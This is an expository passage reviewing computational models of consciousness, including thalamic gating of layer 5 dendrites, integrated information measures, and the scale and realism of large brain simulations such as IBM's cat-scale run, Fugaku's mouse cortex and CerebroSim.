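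Models of anaesthesia also explain EEG activity by different mechanisms. Hashemi, Hutt and colleagues (2014), in *Reproduction of EEG power spectrum over frontal region during the propofol-induced general anesthesia*, reproduced the characteristic slow and alpha activity with a model that has no inhibitory cells in the cortex. Wang, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2015), in *EEG slow-wave mediates the fragmentation and coupling of cortical networks*, attributed the slow waves to weaker gap junctions between cortical neurons. Neither Krishnan's nor Soplata's account relies on gap junctions.

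The same problem arises within a single model. Nobody is sure how inhibition changes in sleep, so Krishnan and colleagues tried three alternatives to their original assumption. They kept GABA constant, let only its background level follow measured concentrations, or let that level fall together with acetylcholine. The last two changed inhibition in opposite directions during non-REM sleep. All three versions went through the four states in the right order and differed only in details such as how well spindles formed.

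Reproducing a waking rhythm in a simulation shows that a proposed mechanism could work, but it is very weak evidence that the brain uses that mechanism. This may not matter much for a theory that depends only on the overall pattern of activity, such as the dynamic core hypothesis, but it matters a great deal for dendritic integration theory and Whyte and colleagues' account, because they specify particular cells and connections.

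Experiments that reverse a state could distinguish between the candidate models better than more EEG comparisons. Drugs that boost acetylcholine can prevent propofol from taking effect in people, according to work that Krishnan and colleagues cite. Their model could reproduce this through its acetylcholine settings. Soplata's might do so through background excitation, since too much of it stops the alpha rhythm. But restoring acetylcholine only in the cortex should have different effects in the two models, because Soplata's rhythm arises in the thalamus and doesn't need the cortex. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus, which also reverses the effects of propofol, would be another test. A model should have to pass it without changing the settings, such as conductances, that produced its anaesthetised state.

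## Joining active dendrites and thalamic loops in one model

In the 2025 model by Whyte and colleagues, the thalamus can change how strongly a layer 5 cell's apical dendrite affects its soma. In the models of sleep and anaesthesia, the thalamus can generate rhythms but can't make this change, which is largely what dendritic integration theory is about. Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum, two of the theory's founders, co-authored the 2025 paper. The network has only 190 neurons: 90 layer 5 pyramidal cells, 90 inhibitory basket cells and 10 matrix cells in the thalamus.

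### A gate that the thalamus controls

The soma of each layer 5 cell follows Izhikevich's two-variable equation. The apical compartment has its own equations, which Richard Naud and Henning Sprekeler published in 2018. They imitate a calcium spike without modelling individual channels:

$$C\frac{dv_d}{dt} = -l(v_d - v_r) + g f(v_d) + u_d + m H(t - t_s) + I$$

$$f(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v + 38)/6}}, \qquad \frac{du_d}{dt} = a\left[b(v_d - v_r) - u_d\right]$$

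Here $v_d$ is the dendrite's voltage, and $l$ is the leak that pulls it back to its resting value $v_r$. The term $g f(v_d)$ represents the calcium current, which grows as the voltage rises and drives the voltage higher. The slower current $u_d$ opposes it. $H$ switches on 0.5 ms after the soma spikes at time $t_s$ and stays on for 2 ms, adding a current $m$ for the back-propagating spike. $I$ is the synaptic input.

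The published parameters are $C = 170$ pF, $l = 24.3$ nS, $v_r = -70$ mV, $g = 1{,}200$ pA, $m = 2{,}600$ pA, $a = 1/30$ per ms and $b = -13$ nS. With a constant $I$, the equations then give approximately these results:

| Constant input to the dendrite | Dendritic voltage before the spike | Effect of one back-propagating spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pA | −70 mV | The voltage peaks near −42 mV and falls back |
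| 400 pA | −58 mV | The voltage stays above −30 mV for about 40 ms |
| 600 pA | −50 mV | The voltage settles near −25 mV while the input lasts |

If the dendrite's voltage passes −30 mV, the soma can switch to the reset values of a bursting cell. A 400 pA input and a somatic spike can together cause a burst, as in BAC firing, though neither is enough alone. Whyte and colleagues calculate that a lasting plateau, the high-voltage state in the last row, first becomes possible at 539 pA. Above 647 pA the resting state disappears, and the dendrite goes to the plateau without a somatic spike.

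All this assumes that signals can pass between the two compartments. In the model, that depends on a variable $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\frac{q}{\tau} + (1 - q)\sum_j \delta(t - t_j), \qquad \tau = 800 \text{ ms}$$

Each thalamic spike, at time $t_j$, pushes $q$ towards 1, and $q$ decays between spikes. The value of $q$ is both the probability that a back-propagating spike reaches the dendrite and the probability that a dendritic plateau makes the soma burst. If the two steps are independent, both succeed 81% of the time when $q$ is 0.9 but only 1% when $q$ is 0.1. After one second without thalamic spikes, $q$ has fallen by about 70%. Whyte and colleagues chose this slow decay to match the metabotropic glutamate receptors that Suzuki and Larkum had blocked.

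Each matrix cell receives input from nine neighbouring layer 5 cells and excites the apical compartments of the same nine, forming a closed loop. Layer 5 spikes excite the thalamus, which opens the gate and makes further bursts more likely.

The model assumes that the thalamic gate exists, so the simulations can't test whether it does. Evidence for it has to come from experiments such as Suzuki and Larkum's. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, also conclude that the thalamus makes the coupling possible. Acetylcholine also affected coupling in the mice, but it has no counterpart in the model.

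### Detecting a weak touch

Whyte and colleagues imitated the whisker experiments of Takahashi and colleagues by giving every cell random background input and sending a 200 ms current pulse to one neighbourhood of layer 5 cells. They counted the layer 5 spikes over the following second and scored the trial as a detection if the count passed a threshold chosen to minimise misses and false alarms.

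As in the mice, the probability of detection followed an S-shaped curve as the pulse grew stronger. When Whyte and colleagues added 300 pA to the apical compartments, the network detected weaker pulses and gave more false alarms. When they applied 300 pA of inhibition to either the apical compartments or the thalamic cells, the network needed stronger pulses for detection.

Inhibiting the dendrites kept them further from the current at which a plateau becomes possible. Inhibiting the thalamus changed that distance much less, but it lowered $q$, so fewer signals passed between dendrite and soma. The proportion of bursting cells fell by a similar amount in both cases, so an experimenter could not determine from a mouse's licks alone whether the dendrites or the thalamus had been inhibited.

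The model's agreement with the mice is qualitative and partly due to the scoring. The simulated observer counts spikes, and bursts contain more of them, so anything that makes bursts more common also raises the detection rate. A second analysis that didn't depend on a single threshold gave the same pattern, but it still used spike counts.

Whyte and colleagues in effect accept this. They think bursting matters because it determines how easily a stimulus can start activity that circulates through the cortex and thalamus. They attribute awareness to the circuit as a whole rather than to single cells, which makes it harder to argue that real dendrites are essential.

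### Rivalry between two images

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image, and people usually see one for a few seconds, then the other. The images stay the same while the experience changes, so researchers can look for neural activity that changes with the experience.

The 90 layer 5 cells form a ring, and each prefers lines at a slightly different angle. Whyte and colleagues kept the circuit parameters from the touch task and sent strong input to opposite sides of the ring, as if one eye saw lines at right angles to those seen by the other. The group that first established a loop with the thalamus began to burst and silenced the other group through the basket cells. The researchers took a group to represent the current percept if it fired at least 5 spikes per second faster than its rival for more than 250 ms.

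A slow potassium current gradually weakened the dominant cells' firing until the suppressed cells could fire a few single spikes, which activated the thalamus. The gate opened, bursts followed, and the percept switched. While a group was dominant, about half of its cells were in the bursting state at any moment.

Whyte and colleagues had added the slow current to make percepts last about as long as they do in people, so the average duration does not test the model. Modern versions of two laws that Willem Levelt proposed in 1965 are better tests. The first is that a difference in strength between the images mainly lengthens the periods in which people see the stronger one. In the model, weakening one input from 1,400 to 1,250 spikes per second lengthened the stronger percept from about 3 to 6.5 seconds and shortened the weaker one to about 2 seconds. The second is that strengthening both images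 makes the percepts alternate faster. In the model, raising both inputs from 1,350 to 1,500 spikes per second increased the rate from about 8 to 15 switches a minute. A larger version with 2,000 cortical cells was also consistent with both laws.

Still, several models without dendrites also reproduce these laws, so the simulated interventions matter more. Whyte and colleagues excited the apical compartments on both sides of the ring, which slowed the alternation between percepts. Inhibiting the apical compartments or the thalamus sped it up.

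This prediction is useful because stronger visual input to the somas had the opposite effect, speeding up the switching. If tuft input only added excitation, we would expect it to do the same. Whyte and colleagues propose testing the prediction in mice with plaids, which are overlapping moving gratings that an observer can see either as one pattern or as two patterns sliding past each other. Mice are poor subjects for binocular rivalry because their two eyes share only about 40° of the visual field, compared with about 120° in humans.

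They also predict that activity in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with many matrix cells, should follow what the subject perceives rather than the image shown. They cite human imaging and monkey recordings that support this, though other theories that give the thalamus a role could explain the same result.

The model's matrix cells are questionable. In their 2024 review, Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues argued that matrix axons spread too widely to maintain specific contents, and gave that role to core cells. The 2025 model has no core cells, and each of its matrix cells reaches only nine neighbours with similar preferences. This narrow projection lets the matrix loop maintain a specific percept. If the axons were as diffuse as those in the review, a dominant group might open the gate for its rival too.

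Another weak point is the model's reliance on coupling between the two compartments. The model still produced rivalry after large changes in how readily the cells burst, but only if the coupling was reliable. Whyte and colleagues assume that it is reliable in waking. That assumption is least certain for humans, because coupling is weaker in slices of human cortex.

### Bursting and integrated information

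Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting*, studied the state of a network rather than its performance on a task. Their network also consists of layer 5 cells, each with two compartments whose coupling depends on the thalamus. They varied the matrix input and found that integrated information was highest when the cells burst together in groups that kept changing. At that level of input, the bursting rate resembled that of real layer 5 cells, and the network showed signs of being near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective activity.

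Munn, Whyte and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal tunes neuronal avalanches across a directed percolation critical point*, describe what happens around such a boundary in a grid of 4,900 two-compartment cells. One parameter, which stands for arousal, sets the probability that dendritic input makes a cell burst. The share of bursting cells rose smoothly with this parameter, but the pattern changed:

- At low arousal, bursts were rare and soon died out.
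- At intermediate arousal, they spread in cascades of widely varying size. The share of bursting cells fluctuated most here.
- At high arousal, cells across the whole grid burst together.

In recordings of 289 bursting neurons from an awake mouse, the fluctuations also peaked at intermediate to high arousal, which the researchers estimated from pupil size. So more bursting isn't always better in these models. But the grid does not simulate thalamic cells, so cortical activity can't affect arousal the way it affects the gate in Whyte and colleagues' network.

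Whyte and colleagues describe the quantity calculated in the 2023 study as an approximate measure of integrated information. Researchers use several such measures. *Integrated Information in the Spiking–Bursting Stochastic Model* compares two of them. The simpler one is called "whole minus sum":

$$\Phi_{\text{WMS}} = I(X_{t-\tau};\, X_t) - \sum_k I(M^k_{t-\tau};\, M^k_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $X$ is the state of the whole network, and $M^k$ is the state of one of its parts. The formula takes the mutual information between the network's past and present, and subtracts the mutual information between each part's past and present.

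If two cells, each either on or off, always copy each other's previous state, and all four combinations are equally likely, the pair's past fully determines its present, giving 2 bits of information. Neither cell's past reveals anything about its own present, so the result is 2 − 0 = 2. But if both cells are always in the same state and never change, the pair's past gives 1 bit about its present and so does each cell's, so the result is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. The second measure compares how well one could decode the network's past from its present with and without accounting for the links between its parts.

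The Φ of integrated information theory depends on what the physical parts of a system would do in every possible state. Neither measure is this Φ, because both depend on how the network happened to behave and on how the researcher divided it into parts.

Integrated information can also peak at moderate activity in networks without dendrites. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) found this in small networks of logic gates. Integrated information was low when all gates were silent or all were active, and highest at intermediate firing rates. The 2023 model gives a biological reason why a cortex might operate in the middle range, but integrated information would probably peak in that range in many other networks.

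Models without dendrites can also reproduce the effects of stimulating the thalamus. Müller, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes*, simulated average activity in the cortex and thalamus. When they stimulated the matrix nuclei under simulated propofol, waking-like activity returned, as in the macaque experiments. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* describes a model of the macaque brain tuned to look anaesthetised. Raising the excitability of either the central or the ventrolateral thalamus increased the model's integrated information, but the central thalamus had the larger effect. Recovery under thalamic stimulation therefore supports a role for the thalamus, but provides little evidence about coupling inside layer 5 cells.

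In a related criticism, *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* argues that the simulations by Munn and colleagues support the idea that bursting optimises information transmission but do not imply any specific function for bursting.

### Testing the circuit in people

Mice can't describe what they experience, and researchers can rarely record from single cells in people. *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* (2025) argues that researchers can still test apical amplification and dendritic integration theory in humans, partly by combining brain recordings with biophysical models.

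Electric and magnetic recordings (EEG and MEG) mostly detect currents that flow along the apical dendrites of many pyramidal cells at once. Excitatory input near the soma tends to send current up the dendrite, and input to the tuft tends to send it down. Researchers can therefore simulate a patch of cortex, vary the timing and depth of its inputs, and compare the EEG or MEG signal it would produce with a real recording.

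*Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* applies this approach to a signal that appears when people notice a faint sound. Whyte and colleagues cite such modelling as evidence that awareness comes with more input to the upper cortical layers, where matrix axons end. The auditory model also supports a role for layer 5 cells, but *Laminar specificity* acknowledges that direct evidence for this is lacking. It proposes looking for that evidence with high-field fMRI and with MEG and EEG methods that separate the cortical layers.

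Many mechanisms could produce the same signal, as with the rhythms in the models of sleep. Increased input to the upper layers could come from the thalamus or other cortical areas, and it could reach the tuft without causing a calcium spike. A convincing test in humans would need a signal that only active, coupled dendrites can produce, or a drug that changes the coupling and little else.

Human tests would still add to the mouse experiments because people can say whether they noticed the sound. If the predicted activity appeared whenever people acted on a sound, even when they reported not hearing it, it would be a poor candidate for the basis of awareness.

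### What a network of 190 neurons can establish

In Whyte and colleagues' simulations, coupled dendrites and a matrix loop are sufficient, under their assumptions, to produce mouse-like detection curves and human-like rivalry. The interventions also show what the mechanism contributes within the model. Neither result shows that anything experiences a touch or an image. In these simulations, "awareness" means that a spike count passed a threshold or that one group of cells fired faster than another. Whyte and colleagues call these definitions operational and suggest that matrix–layer 5 loops may be one necessary component of perceptual awareness.

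They also note that the circuit is compatible with global workspace theory, higher-order theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. This is convenient for a proposed mechanism, but it means the model's success can't help decide between those theories.

Aru, Larkum and Shine, who helped develop the model, argue in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023) that consciousness may require much more than the model includes. They use dendritic integration theory to question whether AI systems are conscious, since those systems lack two-compartment neurons and a thalamus. But they suspect that even this level of detail misses much of the relevant biology, such as the processes by which living cells maintain themselves. On that view, adding a second compartment and a thalamic gate to a program would not make it conscious.

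Even so, the small network meets requirements that far larger ones do not. Its apical compartments can trigger bursts, the thalamus can switch the coupling on and off, and the matrix loop is closed. The Blue Brain and Allen cortical circuits lack the closed loop, and the thalamus in Izhikevich and Edelman's model doesn't control the coupling. The gate adds only one variable per cell, so scale does not explain these differences.

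The small network has no reticular nucleus, no upper-layer pyramidal cells and no feedback from other cortical areas, and random spikes replace most contextual input. Signals pass between cells without delay, so the model can't be used to test Bachmann and colleagues' explanation of backward masking. It also has no sleep-like state.

Other models fill some of these gaps. *Two-compartment neuronal spiking model expressing brain-state specific apical-amplification, -isolation and -drive regimes* (2023) describes a cell whose apical input can amplify its response, have no effect on the soma, or drive the cell by itself, depending on brain state. *Metabotropic Glutamatergic Signaling Adaptively Controls Trans-thalamic Communication* describes a network of 7,600 neurons with two cortical areas, a higher-order thalamic nucleus that links them, and a reticular nucleus. The network's layer 5 cells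 have a dendritic calcium current, and it includes both classes of inhibitory neuron that apical amplification requires.

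## Judging claims of mouse-scale, cat-scale and human-scale simulation

Whyte and colleagues' network has 190 neurons, whereas the simulations that make headlines have millions or billions. Those counts are hard to compare because simulations also differ in how detailed each neuron is and how many synapses it has. In 2007, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM ran a "mouse-scale" cortical simulation with 8 million neurons, and in November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented one of the whole mouse cortex with about 9 million. The IBM model treated each neuron as a point, while the newer one divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. But the IBM model had more synapses, about 50 billion compared with 26 billion. The IBM total is based on the 6,300 synapses per neuron reported in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a Fudan University paper that surveys earlier simulations.

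### What to ask

A reader who sees a claim about size can ask these questions:

1. How many neurons are there, and what share of the animal's brain is that? A mouse has about 10 million neurons in its cortex and 70 million in its brain, so a "mouse cortex" is a long way from a "mouse brain".
2. How many synapses does each neuron have?
3. How many compartments does each neuron have, and can the dendrites spike?
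4. Where does the wiring come from?
5. How long does the computer take to simulate one second, and how fast are the neurons firing? Every spike costs work, so a quiet network runs faster.
6. How much time did the researchers simulate in total?
7. Which recordings did they compare the model with, and had they already tuned it to them?

The second question matters because modellers often cut the number of synapses to save memory. Suppose a neuron has $K$ synapses of strength $J$, each receiving independent spikes at rate $\nu$. The mean and variance of its input are then proportional to

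$$\mu \propto K J \nu, \qquad \sigma^2 \propto K J^2 \nu$$

If a modeller cuts $K$ by a factor of 20 and makes the remaining synapses 20 times stronger, the mean input to each neuron stays the same but its variance is 20 times too large. Making them only about 4.5 times stronger preserves the variance but leaves the mean too small, so the modeller has to add a constant current to make up the difference. Even this doesn't generally preserve the correlations between neurons' activity.

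Every simulation of a whole cortex contains guessed connections because the wiring data are incomplete. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* notes that no cell-level wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain exists, only maps of how strongly its regions connect. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in great detail, but the whole brain is about 500 times larger, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

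A simulation's speed limits what researchers can study with it. A few seconds of simulated time might be enough to see a response travel round a thalamic loop, but not to study learning or a night's sleep. Izhikevich and Edelman's network needed 30 simulated minutes before it could sustain its own activity. At 640 times slower than real time, that would take about 13 days.

### IBM's cat

Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Modha and colleagues presented their cat-scale work at a supercomputing conference in November 2009. One of their networks had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, with wiring based on measurements from the cortex and thalamus. It ran on a computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, the program ran 643 times slower than real time for each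 hertz of average firing rate, so at 2 Hz one simulated second would take about 21 minutes.

The paper's abstract, quoted in KurzweilAI's *The cat is out of the bag* (2009), says the simulations use "phenomenological spiking neurons" and "exceed the scale of the cat cortex". Phenomenological neurons copy the firing of real cells without modelling the underlying mechanisms, and the ones used here were point neurons. The claim about scale was true, since Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues later counted only about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex. The abstract doesn't claim that the network could see, move or think like a cat.

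IBM was less precise in its publicity, calling the simulation "near-real-time" in an announcement carried in R&D World's *Moving Closer to a Cognitive Computing Chip*. But Modha wrote on his blog that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, as The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) reported. Journalists made stronger claims. Discover's *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* treated the size of the network as a measure of ability, and Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* later reported that the group had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat.

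Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project was modelling neurons in far more detail, wrote a furious e-mail to IBM and made it public. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* quotes him calling the work a "hoax and a PR stunt". He said his own team could immediately run a similar "network of points" on such a machine, but that it would be a waste of time. He also said IBM's simulation didn't even reach the level of an ant's brain.

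Markram was right that the model lacked most of the biology of a cat's cortex. But "hoax" implies that Modha's team had hidden this, and they stated in the abstract what kind of neuron they used. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explains that the paper compared the simulation with a cat only in its numbers of neurons and synapses. The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing rather than neuroscience. Horst Simon, one of the researchers, said in Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009) that they still had "a long way to go" to a computer as quick and efficient as a human brain.

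### Reaching human numbers

Izhikevich had exceeded the human brain's neuron count four years before the cat-scale simulation, with a 100-billion-neuron version of his thalamocortical model. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. The computers couldn't store the synapses, so the program recreated them at every time step and then discarded them. Izhikevich said that simulating a single second could make no significant contribution to neuroscience.

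In 2012, Theodore Wong, Modha and colleagues at IBM reported a simulation with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as in a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The network had about two billion copies of a small computing unit intended for a brain-inspired chip, each with 256 neurons and 256 synapses per neuron. The team modelled the long-range connections on those of a macaque brain. This time the team stated that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

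The following year, a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Japan to simulate a randomly connected network. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that the network had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and that one simulated second took about 41 minutes. The team wanted to test the software and the machine, and didn't expect to learn anything new about the brain. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a later K computer run with 6.04 billion neurons in a layered sheet of 1,073 square centimetres, more than a third of the human cortex.

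Fudan University's Digital Brain, published in 2024, has 86 billion point neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its designers set the wiring using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of a person's brain, then tuned the model until it reproduced that person's functional MRI (fMRI) signals. The K computer simulation was not tied to data in this way. However, fMRI measures slow changes in blood oxygen, averaged over a very large number of neurons, so a good match provides little information about individual cells. A match is also a weaker test when the model has been fitted to the same kind of signal.

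*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) criticises both the Fudan model and Izhikevich and Edelman's model for greatly reducing the number of synapses per neuron and for giving every brain area the same average number. The Fudan model averages about 560 synapses per neuron. This figure slightly exaggerates the reduction, because most neurons in a human brain are tiny cerebellar cells that receive only a handful of inputs, but cortical neurons receive thousands.

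Pronold and colleagues made the opposite choice, simulating only 3.47 million point neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those in a human cortical hemisphere, but giving them 42.8 billion synapses, or about 12,300 each. The model has 34 small columns, one for each area of the hemisphere, with a realistic density of cells and synapses. The researchers compared its activity with recordings of human neurons and with fMRI data. At first the areas barely influenced one another, but after the researchers strengthened the connections between areas, the model reproduced some features of both kinds of data.

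So the smaller model is arguably more realistic, at least in its local circuits. It still can't be used to test the dendritic theories, because it has no dendrites. It also leaves out layer 1, because few neurons have their cell bodies there, and replaces the thalamus with random input.

### Human-scale claims in 2025 and 2026

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues estimated in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (December 2025) that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. The largest network they simulated ran on 1,024 graphics processors of another computer and works out at about 230 million neurons. For larger sizes, they had a few processors each build their share of a hypothetical network and measured the time and memory this took, without simulating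 any neural activity.

The distinction was missing from popular coverage. Futurism's *Computer Brain* said the team had shown that a network of cortical size could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER".

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a run of that kind in *CerebroSim*, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their simulation has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model, but fewer than IBM's 2012 run.

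The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire points, and the synapses don't change through learning. To wire the neurons, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small volumes, or voxels, and used MRI to estimate how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. This gives at most about 400 million connection strengths, so each represents some 250,000 synapses on average. The specific neurons that connect are chosen at random from those in each voxel, and a cortical voxel contains almost 870,000 neurons.

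CerebroSim can avoid storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program can use that neuron's identity and a fixed random seed to recompute which cells it contacts and the strength and delay of each connection. In test simulations of a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to about a fifth. The method depends on the synapses being random and unchanging, so a measured wiring diagram, or one altered by experience, would have to be stored.

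Feng and colleagues say that their system makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders, but their evidence is thin. They show the firing of 5,638 cells in a "normal" and an "epilepsy" condition and describe how the patterns differ, but don't compare either with recordings of real neurons. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals. The main phase of the full run took a little under an hour of computation, but they don't state in the text how much simulated brain time this covered, so its speed relative to real time can't be calculated.

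### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex is the best example of a large, detailed model. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute led the project. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The cell models and the map of connections between regions come from Allen Institute databases.

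Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments. At 200 compartments per cell, the program would calculate 1.8 billion voltages, slightly more than IBM's cat-scale simulation did. IBM's simulation included more neurons but treated each one as a single point, while this program also models the cells' shapes.

Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for this level of detail. Its speed came partly from new software and partly from using over 145,000 nodes. In *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex*, Dura-Bernal and colleagues' motor cortex model, with about 10,000 neurons, took two hours per simulated second on a 64-node computer. But the motor cortex researchers could run more than 100,000 simulations, and had checked their model's firing in rest and movement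 against recordings from mice. For most questions about how a circuit works, those runs and checks are more useful than a few million more neurons.

The Fugaku model does not have active dendrites, so it cannot produce BAC firing. According to *Publication* on the website of Neulite, the program that simulated the neurons, the run used "perisomatic" cells. These cells have their ion channels at the soma, as the Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* explains. The institute's model of visual cortex cannot produce BAC firing either. A figure in the University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), the Japanese version of the announcement, mentions changing calcium levels and 15 types of ion channel, which can give the impression that the Fugaku model's dendrites are active.

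Neulite can't simulate NMDA spikes either. Its *Specifications and Limitations* lists only one kind of synapse, whose conductance, unlike an NMDA receptor's, doesn't depend on the dendrite's voltage.

The model has no thalamus either. Neulite, as documented, doesn't accept recorded spikes or input from "virtual" cells, so it couldn't replay thalamic activity the way the Allen model of visual cortex does. Its only external input is a constant current. The model also lacks plasticity and neuromodulators. Arkhipov lists both as things still to add, along with more detailed sensory input.

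He also told GeekWire that a successful run doesn't make the model complete or accurate, and that the team was talking about technical feasibility. More realistic models would need much more experimental data. The Allen Institute nevertheless lists "understanding cognition and consciousness" among the possible uses. The model might help with theories about activity spreading across the cortex. According to ScienceAlert's *Supercomputer Creates One of the Most Realistic Virtual Brains Ever Seen*, the team has already used it to study how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. The model can't yet help with theories about apical–somatic coupling or thalamic loops.

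### The cases side by side

The synapses per neuron in this table are averages, calculated from the totals.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Compartments per neuron | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | 1 | Measurements from cortex and thalamus |
| IBM chip design, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | 1 | Macaque long-range connections |
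| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 6,000 | 1 | Random |
| Fudan Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 1 | Human MRI |
| Pronold and colleagues, 2024 | 3.47 million | 42.8 billion | 12,300 | 1 | Human MRI and microscopy, with rules to fill gaps |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Hundreds | Mouse map of connections between regions |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 1 | Human MRI, random within voxels |

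The models rank differently depending on the measure. IBM's chip design has the most neurons but the fewest synapses per neuron, while Pronold and colleagues' model has the fewest neurons and the most synapses per neuron. Only the Fugaku model includes dendrites.

### Why neuron count says little about consciousness

The human brain gives us good reason not to treat the number of neurons as a measure of consciousness. About 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people with severe cerebellar damage remain conscious. Feng Yu and colleagues described a woman in China who was born without a cerebellum. She had trouble with movement and slightly slurred speech, but could describe her symptoms to her doctors. If someone can be conscious without four fifths of these neurons, consciousness must depend on something about the rest, such as their structure or connections.

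Most of the requirements set by theories of consciousness don't depend on a simulation's size. If a model's layer 5 cells lack calcium channels in their apical dendrites, adding a billion more cells like them won't supply the channels. The same goes for a switch that uncouples the dendrite, or for a matrix cell that projects back to layer 1. Whyte and colleagues included all three, in simplified form, in a network smaller than many that run on a laptop.

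Size helps with some requirements. Long-range feedback to layer 1 must come from other areas, which a small model like the 2015 Blue Brain circuit leaves out. Larger networks can also hold more distinct patterns of activity, which is relevant to the dynamic core hypothesis. But that hypothesis is about how the patterns in different parts of the network are related, and even a network of a billion neurons can have zero neural complexity.

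Arkhipov thinks that Fugaku could fit a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, over 600 times as many as the mouse cortex model has. Giving the mouse model's layer 5 cells active dendrites and connecting them to a simulated thalamus would probably take much less additional memory than scaling up to a macaque brain. It would be harder to find out which channels each cell type's dendrites should have and where the thalamic axons should end, because nobody has measured these for most of the 86 regions.

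## Networks fitted to recordings compared with mechanistic simulations

The simulations described so far are built from cells and synapses, and their builders then check whether the resulting activity is realistic. Researchers can also start from the activity, by recording thousands of neurons and training an artificial neural network to predict what those neurons do. A "digital twin" of this kind requires no measurements of ion channels or wiring. Unlike the Blue Brain and Allen models, it predicts the activity of particular neurons in a particular animal.

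### A twin of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. The mice could run on a treadmill, but their heads were held still while they watched natural videos. A microscope tracked the light from a protein that glows when calcium rises in an active cell. Only excitatory neurons carried the protein.

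The network has four modules:

1. The perspective module uses the position of the eye to calculate how the screen looks to the mouse.
2. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into signals that represent the mouse's behaviour and attention.
3. The core combines these signals with the video and extracts visual features. It has convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and a recurrent part that carries information from one moment to the next.
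4. The readout gives each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights.

The predicted response of neuron $i$ is essentially a weighted sum:

$$\hat r_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x_i, y_i, t)$$

Here $\phi_k(x_i, y_i, t)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the neuron's location at time $t$, and $w_{ik}$ is the neuron's weight for that feature.

Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three modules to new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. They scored the predictions on stimuli that they had kept out of the training:

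$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC}{CC_{\max}}$$

$CC$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. $CC_{\max}$ is the estimated correlation a perfect model would reach. It is below 1 because a real neuron's response varies across repeats of the same stimulus.

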